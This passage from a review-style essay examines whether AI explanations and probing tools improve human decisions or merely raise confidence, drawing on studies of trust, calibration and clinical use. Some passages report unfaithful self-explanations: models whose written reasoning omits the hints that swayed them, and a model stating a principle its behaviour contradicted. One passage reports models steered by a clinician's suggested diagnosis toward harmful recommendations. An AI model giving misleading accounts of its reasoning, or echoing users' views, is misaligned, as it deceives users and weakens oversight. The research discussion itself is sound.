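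*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the claim that users trust false explanations as much as genuine ones. In the study, 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing headlines with an assistant's help. They rated responses with various kinds of explanation, including deliberately false reasons that the researchers had told the model to give. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of response (p = 0.60), and most participants said they trusted the assistant whatever it wrote. But when participants ranked responses side by side, they ranked those with false reasons significantly lower.

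A person using an assistant normally sees one explanation at a time, so the individual ratings are probably closer to ordinary use. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that people trusted the responses equally. The researchers also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful and could not confirm this. Choosing a headline is a matter of taste, so the study cannot show whether false explanations led to wrong decisions.

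In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people reported similar trust in a highly accurate classifier whether its explanations were truthful or random, but followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that reported trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions. They asked 80 people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them suggestions from a fake AI system that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a plausible explanation for each suggestion, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

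People shown these bogus explanations were less likely to follow the suggestions, yet they reported more trust in the system. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so that difference is uncertain. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any suggestions, getting 70% of its answers right compared with 63%, so it may have had better reasons to keep its own answers.

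*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026) compared people's ratings of faithfulness with a separate measure of it. Eight participants rated explanations for 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the measure, and they trusted explanations of wrong decisions nearly as much as explanations of right ones. But the measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as important. Those words show what a person thinks a model should use, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness this way. The finding about wrong decisions is more convincing because it does not depend on this measure, although eight people are too few to represent users in general.

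### When plausibility is good evidence

A plausibility check can still be useful. An experienced loan officer knows roughly what people in various jobs earn and what their loans cost. If 95% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones seem reasonable to her, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. When a recommendation seems reasonable to her, the probability that it is right then rises from 80% to about 90%, which may be enough for a small loan.

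Her expectations come from years of cases that the explanation did not influence, so her judgement at least partly meets the conditions for validation. It is a weaker check if the model learned from decisions that she and her colleagues made, because their old mistakes may seem reasonable to her.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) shows that medical knowledge affects how people judge models' answers. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated several models' answers to medical questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, so a layperson who preferred the clearest answer could have chosen a worse one. The groups were small and rated different qualities, so the comparison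 gives only a rough idea of how much expertise helped.

People who know a topic may still not examine an explanation. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people chose which of two answers they trusted more when one was objectively better. They did not always choose the better one, and some overlooked the explanations when they felt sure they understood the topic.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a language model's explanation of its own answer as an argument for the user to evaluate, rather than as a report of how the model reached it. A doctor could then weigh the evidence for and against a diagnosis and make the final decision. Plausibility is useful here if the doctor can recognise a bad argument. The researchers note that a non-expert may be convinced by technical terms in an explanation that a doctor would reject.

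### Predicting a model and verifying its answer

Early research on whether language models' explanations are faithful concentrated on failures. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who influenced models' answers by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering multiple-choice options. The models' written reasoning did not mention these influences. More recently, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that all of them sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, but most of them rarely did so when the hint took some working out.

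Another approach is to compare what affects a model's answer with what its explanation mentions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by identifying which concepts in a question most affect the answer. The paper found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful, and warns that these can make users overconfident. Earlier research summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

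However, an explanation can leave something out and still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next, a property called simulatability. They asked 18 models about cases from seven datasets, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it.

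The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

**Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation can contain information about its behaviour that an outsider could not work out from the answer.

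Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

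Language models made all the predictions in this experiment, so people might gain less from the same explanations, or more if they know the subject. But even if people gained just as much, they would be learning to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. The formula compares each prediction with the model's answer for the second patient, regardless of whether that patient has heart disease.

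The same limit applies when a user tests an explanation by running the model. Randl et al. (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked language models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions and found that the suggested changes did not always alter the prediction. They therefore generated several candidates, ran each through the model, and kept those that changed its prediction. This check does not show whether the original prediction was right.

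Suppose the model counts every loan listed in a file, including those the applicant has paid off, and its explanation includes this rule. The officer can now predict all its recommendations, right or wrong. If she checks only that the model behaved as its explanation described, every recommendation will pass. The likelihood ratio of that check is 1, so passing it does not change the probability that a particular refusal is right. The explanation can still help her choose a better check, such as asking the lender which of the listed loans are still open.

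## Why confidence can rise when accuracy does not

If right and wrong recommendations pass a check equally often, a pass should not change the loan officer's confidence. She may well feel surer anyway, because a probing tool can raise one kind of confidence without justifying a rise in other kinds.

| Confidence in... | The question she answers | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How likely is this recommendation to be right? | The model is right that often |
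| Her understanding of the model | How well do I know how it decides? | She can predict its output for new applicants |
| Her own decision | How likely am I to be right about this applicant? | Her final decisions are right that often |

Understanding of a model and trust in it can move in opposite directions. If a loan officer discovers that the model counts loans people have already paid off, she understands it better but should trust it less.

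### When a rise in confidence is deserved

A person is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about 80% of the decisions she is 80% sure of should be right. Suppose the officer judges 100 applications without a tool and then 100 similar ones with a tool. The table shows two possible results.

| Invented example | Average confidence | Right decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
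| No tool | 70% | 70 of 100 |
| Tool that helps her find outdated debts | 80% | 80 of 100 |
| Tool that she uses only for plausibility checks | 80% | 71 of 100 |

With the first tool, she deserves to be more confident. With the second, she has earned only one of the ten extra points.

An average can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers often group decisions by confidence and compare each group with its own accuracy:

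**Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the group × |confidence − accuracy|)**

Suppose the officer with the second tool was 90% confident about 60 applications and got 42 of them right (70%). She was 65% confident about the other 40 and got 29 right (72.5%). Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.15, although her average confidence is only nine points above her accuracy.

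Her confidence can be well calibrated without showing her which decisions to recheck. If she is 70% confident about every application and right about 70 in 100, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 mistakes from the rest. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures sensitivity using confidence ratings instead of decisions to accept or reject.

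### Confidence in a language model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures. Their 301 participants read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Participants could not see those probabilities. The table gives the AUC for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

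| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so anyone who expected them to perform as usual would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions does not explain why people's estimates were so much worse than the models' probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

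In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

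These models are now old, and newer ones may write more revealing explanations. But the 2026 chatbot experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Batista and Griffiths also found that confidence could rise without good reason.

People can also misjudge their own performance when a model helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a paper by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, whose subtitle refers to a disconnect between performance and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model and did not recognise that their performance declined in a later exam without it.

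### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each one worked, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

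Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using a probing tool. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. People could load new samples of requests or enter an imaginary one and see its predicted risk. At several points, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. One group worked alone online, and the other had a moderator on a video call.

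| Average result | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-rating after seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the tool | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| Right answers out of 8 (guessing: 1.86) | 2.66 | 2.85 |

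Exploring the tool significantly raised online participants' ratings. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. The test questions alone did not lower ratings in either group, even though most answers were wrong. Participants became significantly less confident when they saw their results.

The test was strict because, for six of the questions, people had to place the model's estimate in the right 20-point range, and a near miss counted as wrong. They still did better than chance, so they had learned something. The final online ratings were lower than those people gave before they saw any explanations, so some of the illusion existed before they saw the tool. Because everyone could use both the colours and the imaginary requests, the experiment can't show whether being able to probe the model made the illusion stronger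 or weaker.

Chromik and colleagues point to several reasons for the illusion. One is that people who can name the parts of a system may think they know how the parts work together. A loan officer who knows that a model uses income and credit history may wrongly believe she knows how it combines them. Another is that it is hard to say what a complete understanding of a mechanism would include, whereas people can easily tell whether they know a simple fact, such as the capital of France.

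Practice with a tool may add to the confusion. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An officer who has become quick with the sliders might make this mistake about the model behind them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up or get from an AI. If so, a chat window might make her feel she knows the answers to questions she has never asked.

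### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may raise confidence simply by being there. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a person asked others at a library copier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

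*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones describing what the app calculated and how certain it was. A third group saw empty explanations, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

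| People out of 10 who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each group had only ten people, all with a background in information technology, so these figures can suggest an effect but not establish its size. The salad result also has another possible explanation. The empty text promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the people who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the meaningless reason attached to it.

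Other experiments found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues found that people followed song predictions less often when they came with bogus explanations. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation may persuade people only if it sounds normal and the decision seems too minor to think about. A strange explanation can make people less confident in a model than its accuracy justifies.

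Fluency may matter too. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers reduce the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially for novices. The officer might therefore be less likely to open the file after a smooth reply than after one full of gaps, even if both contain the same mistake.

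### Feeling in control

People may also feel better about a model's output if they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In one experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71% chose it, and when they could adjust by only two, 68% did. Even slight control made people more willing to use the model, which improved their accuracy because the model forecast better than they did.

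In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers decided who could adjust the forecasts in the first round. People who could adjust them freely were significantly more satisfied with the process than people who had to accept them, but made significantly less accurate forecasts. They were also slightly more confident that the process had performed well, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.093).

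By the end, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. For the second round, 30% of them chose to leave the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12% of the others. But the others had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen their own errors and may have thought more highly of their own judgement.

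These people controlled the forecasts, whereas a what-if edit leaves the recommendation for the real applicant unchanged. Editing a model's reasoning is a closer comparison. In a study by Pang and colleagues, participants felt more in control and more confident about their decisions with an editable tree than with editable text. But the dilemmas they considered had no right answers, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified.

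Control over an explanation can also lower people's confidence in their understanding. In the 2026 experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, people who chose the settings for counterfactual explanations rated their own understanding lower than people with fixed settings, although both groups understood the model about equally well. The effect may differ from that in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues because that study gave people a simple adjustment to a finished forecast, while Kölmel and colleagues gave them unfamiliar controls and a hard puzzle. Struggling with the controls may remind people how much they don't know.

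### Tests that a belief is bound to pass

A user can also become overconfident by testing a belief only where she expects it to hold. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) introduced the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths adapted. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and let them propose other sets of three to learn whether those fitted too. Many guessed a rule such as "increasing by two" and tried sets like 6, 8, 10. These sets always fitted, because the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 participants found the real rule without first announcing a wrong one.

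Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, describe a positive test strategy, in which a person tests cases that should have the property of interest if her belief is correct. They note that Wason's participants often became quite confident after a series of such tests, usually without good reason.

The same thing can happen with the earlier loan model that uses only income and credit history. It recommends refusing any applicant whose total, z, is below zero. Suppose the officer believes the model refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000 and approves everyone else. She starts with an applicant who has a good credit history and tries three lower incomes.

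| Edit | z | What she expects | Recommendation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| $38,000, good history | −0.1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $30,000, good history | −0.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $20,000, good history | −1.0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| *Not tried:* $60,000, no good history | −1.0 | Approve | Refuse |

All three edits came out as she predicted, but none of them could have contradicted her. The model refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, whatever their credit history, so her belief and the model's actual rule predict the same result for any edit that keeps income below that level. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1. More edits of this kind would not have revealed that credit history matters, but the fourth edit would have.

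In Klayman and Ha's terms, let H be the cases she believes the model will refuse and T the cases it does refuse. A positive test picks a case from H, and it can contradict her only if that case is outside T. Here, every case in H is also in T, so no positive test can reveal her mistake. To find it, she has to test a case outside H and see whether the model refuses it.

Positive tests are sometimes useful. If the officer had believed that the model refuses everyone who earns less than $60,000, trying $50,000 with a good history would have produced an approval and proved her wrong. Klayman and Ha argue that the strategy often works well under realistic conditions, and that people who use it aren't necessarily trying to protect their beliefs. But the user can't tell in advance whether her belief is too narrow or too broad.

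People can do better when they see the problem as finding two rules instead of one. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues used Wason's rule but labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. People treated these as two rules and ran positive tests of both, which greatly improved their success. The officer could likewise test her beliefs about both approvals and refusals.

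Seeing cases that the user did not choose can also expose a mistake. One user of Chromik and colleagues' loan tool soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts. After loading several new samples of borrowers, he noticed one who didn't fit that conclusion.

### When people become more doubtful

People often become less confident when a model expresses doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, participants gave much lower confidence ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am somewhat sure". Some ReTrace users also began to doubt an answer when they saw the model check it repeatedly, although most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

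Doubting a model helps if people mostly doubt its wrong answers. The researchers tested this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the model's wording happened to match its own probability, so that it expressed doubt when that probability was low. People's estimates then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations, and their calibration improved too. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time on questions where the model was right 39% of the time.

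An explanation can also make people less willing to follow a model that performs better than they do. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bakery in 2022 and decide each day how many loaves to order. Participants made their own estimate, then a model suggested an amount. They would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the model.

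| What people learned about the model | Followed its suggestion |
|---|---:|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it was designed as it was | 46.5% |
| How it calculated its suggestions | 39.9% |
| Both | 35.7% |

Only the group that learned both followed the model significantly less than the first group did (p = 0.015, against p = 0.074 for the group that learned only how the model worked). Trust ratings did not fall significantly in either group. Altintas and colleagues infer from participants' comments that people who could follow the calculation thought they could do better themselves, which the researchers call "computational overconfidence". They did not measure people's confidence in their own orders, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, feeling that you understand a model can lead you to rely on it too little as well as too much.

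### What experiments with probing tools have measured

Of these causes, researchers have directly tested only the illusion of explanatory depth with a probing tool, and nobody compared people who could probe the model with people who couldn't. The evidence on empty explanations comes from fixed text, on control from adjustable forecasts, and on positive tests mostly from number puzzles. Liu and colleagues suspected that users of their console edited the features they already had ideas about, but did not record whether those edits could have proved the users wrong.

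The gap is better established than its causes, though it does not always appear. In both of Liu and colleagues' tasks about defendants, people with the console found the help they received more useful but did not make better decisions. By contrast, He and colleagues found that people's confidence rose after they saw a loan model's advice, but it rose no more with a chatbot than with the recommendation alone.

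Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones, so that researchers can tell whether the content makes a difference. Experiments on probing tools need a similar comparison. One group could make its own what-if edits while another watched a recording of the same edits and results. Both would see the same information, so any extra confidence in the first group would come from choosing the edits. Scoring both groups' decisions would show whether the more confident group was also more accurate.

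## Doctors, data scientists and other professional users

Many experiments on probing tools tested online volunteers or students. A professional might do better with the same tool, for reasons that depend on what she knows. An experienced loan officer has independent evidence about what people earn, so she may notice that the income in a self-employed plumber's file is too high. A data scientist is less likely to misread a feature attribution, because he knows that it describes the model and not the causes of default, but he may not know whether the plumber's income is believable.

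### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who know machine learning. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a test. For the test, eleven data scientists explored census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two popular tools. One draws graphs of a model simple enough to read directly, like the model in the pneumonia example, and the other calculates feature attributions for a more complex model.

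| Problem | How it appeared in the test | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---:|
| Outdated data | A question about using a model trained on 1994 records today | 10 |
| Too few cases to diagnose errors | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 |
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38 entered for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two forms | 3 |
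| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employment | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even so, most participants missed all the problems that they could find only by spotting something odd in the data or graphs. General caution about models was enough to notice the other two problems. Participants still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

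The false ages produced a spike at 38, which should have looked as odd as asthma protecting people from pneumonia. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the records, saw that the result matched the tool's, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same false ages, so its result would have matched anyway.

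The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group was significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. However, they were not significantly less confident in the explanations, less willing to deploy the model, or more likely to voice suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model ready to deploy.

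When asked what the scores on a graph's axis represented, only 2% to 6% of participants answered accurately, depending on the graph. About half got it wrong, often because they mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

People with more experience of machine learning read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues describe experience as strongly related to doubt, but the correlations they report are weak. Experience correlated at −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, so it accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in each.

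The people in the survey saw fixed displays and were judging a whole model instead of deciding individual cases. A tool that answers questions might have helped, and one of the eleven people in the first test asked for one that could "follow up". *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes ten practitioners using a different tool. Most managed to answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as how common each answer is before the model considers a case. The paper recommends tutorials even for experienced practitioners.

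### Clinicians who see explanations

Clinicians have knowledge that the data scientists lacked, since they can compare a model's output with what they see in the patient. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested how much this helps. Seven therapists, averaging almost 13 years' experience, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated each patient's movement, then saw a model's rating and could revise their own.

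Each person used two versions of the software. One showed feature attributions, and the other also showed counterfactual explanations, such as how much smaller a shoulder movement would have needed to be to get a lower rating. The researchers chose eight cases for each version so that the model was wrong about five of them, far more often than usual.

Wrong outputs reduced the laypeople's accuracy more than the therapists'. With feature attributions, the laypeople's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, fell by 18.0 points after they saw a wrong output, while the therapists' score fell by 8.6 points. With counterfactual explanations added, the laypeople's score fell by 14.0 points and the therapists' by 2.8.

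Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21%. But that figure is the increase in right decisions of all kinds, 29 out of 136. Their more detailed counts show what changed:

| Effect of adding counterfactual explanations | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer out of 35 | 28 fewer out of 50 |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer out of 21 | 4 fewer out of 30 |
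| Right decisions | 5 more out of 56 | 24 more out of 80 |

The therapists' acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 31 percentage points, and their acceptance of right outputs by 29. They seem to have become more sceptical of all outputs, a change in response bias that helped only because most of the outputs were wrong. If the model had been right 80% of the time, the same changes would have caused about 17 more mistakes per 100 decisions. By these counts, the laypeople became more selective. But the F1 scores fell by only four to six points less with counterfactual explanations, so part of the difference in the counts may have existed before people saw any output.

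People took 75 seconds per decision with the counterfactual explanations and 57 seconds without them. They also trusted the version with explanations less (45 out of 100, compared with 74), which was appropriate because the model was right about only three cases in eight.

In another experiment from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased model. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The same paper describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

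Later evidence on fixed explanations is mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, seeing a model's prediction raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it tested only correct advice, so it could not detect overreliance on wrong advice.

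A result from radiology is more encouraging. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to read cases without help or with advice from a language model in one of three formats. According to a summary by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses (p = 0.004). The researchers believe the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because physicians would also be more accurate if they accepted more of the model's correct answers.

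### Comparing doctors with the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on laypeople and doctors. The 623 laypeople judged from photographs whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model correctly classified 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy (percentage points) | Model right | Model wrong |
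|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Laypeople followed a model's prediction more often when a language model explained it, whether or not the prediction was right. The explanations described real features of the skin but framed them to fit the prediction. For example, when an unusual mole was misclassified as a melanoma, the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match.

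The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease themselves. Working alone, they were right with their first choice 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a language model's explanation. The difference between these gains was not significant, but the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

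Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the model's errors, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes this hard to judge. They were right 11.5% of the time at the start, so following bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The laypeople's accuracy could fall much further because they started at about 70%. The researchers also say that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

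Experience within a profession may reduce the benefit of explanations as well as the harm. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

### Clinicians who can probe the system

Few trials both let clinicians question or adjust a working system and score the decisions they make. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* and report one such trial. Their system, AICare, charts how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit. A doctor can select any of the main risk factors to see its history, compare the patient with others, and read a language model's recommendation.

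Sixteen clinicians used AICare to assess patients with kidney disease or the risk of premature birth. Compared with a baseline condition, they were significantly more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding (p = 0.023), but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively and tried to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior ones used it mainly to organise their own analysis. This suggests that senior clinicians are more willing to probe the system, but the trial was too small to show whether this helped them find errors.

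An earlier study, *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), let medical experts use sliders to change the probabilities of 13 abnormalities listed as reasons for the model's diagnosis. The researchers measured only trust and agreement, so the study cannot show whether the sliders improved diagnoses.

Physicians can also question a general chatbot. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The trial tested access to GPT-4 as a whole, so the benefit may have come from its first answers rather than from the physicians' follow-up questions.

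A chatbot may also simply repeat a physician's own opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave models difficult published cases along with a clinician's suggested diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong. The suggestions could steer models toward accurate or harmful recommendations. If a doctor mentions her suspected diagnosis before asking for a second opinion, the model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that she is right.

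### When doctors check the sources

In the most informative recent experiment, doctors checked a system's sources. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

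The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.74, compared with 0.43 across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, although the tasks were very different. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians did not achieve complementary performance.

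Whether the physicians changed their answers depended heavily on what they thought of the sources:

| Physician's judgement of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The apparent support may not have caused all of these changes, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

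The table also shows that in cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so the check was only slightly stronger than reading a raw trace was for the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment. The physicians knew the subject and were reading real medical literature, but CORA had chosen what they read.

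### What American law assumes

Whether professionals can check a recommendation also matters in law. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for the exemption is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

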